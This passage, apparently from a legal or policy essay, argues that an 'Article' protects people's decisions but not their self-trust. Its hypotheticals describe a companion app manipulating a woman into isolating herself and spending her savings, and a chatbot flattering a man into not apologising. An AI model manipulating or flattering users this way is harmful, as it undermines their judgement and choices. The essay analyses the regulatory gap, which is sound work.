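The larger gap is that the Article protects people's decisions rather than their self-trust. If a companion app persuaded a woman that she couldn't judge people, and she cut off her friends and spent her savings on the app, the Article could well apply. If she only became unsure of herself and otherwise lived much as before, it would be hard to identify a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. The same problem arises when a chatbot inflates someone's self-trust. A man who doesn't apologise to his brother after a flattering chat may have made a worse decision because of it, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured an average effect across hundreds of people, which can't establish that this man would otherwise have apologised.
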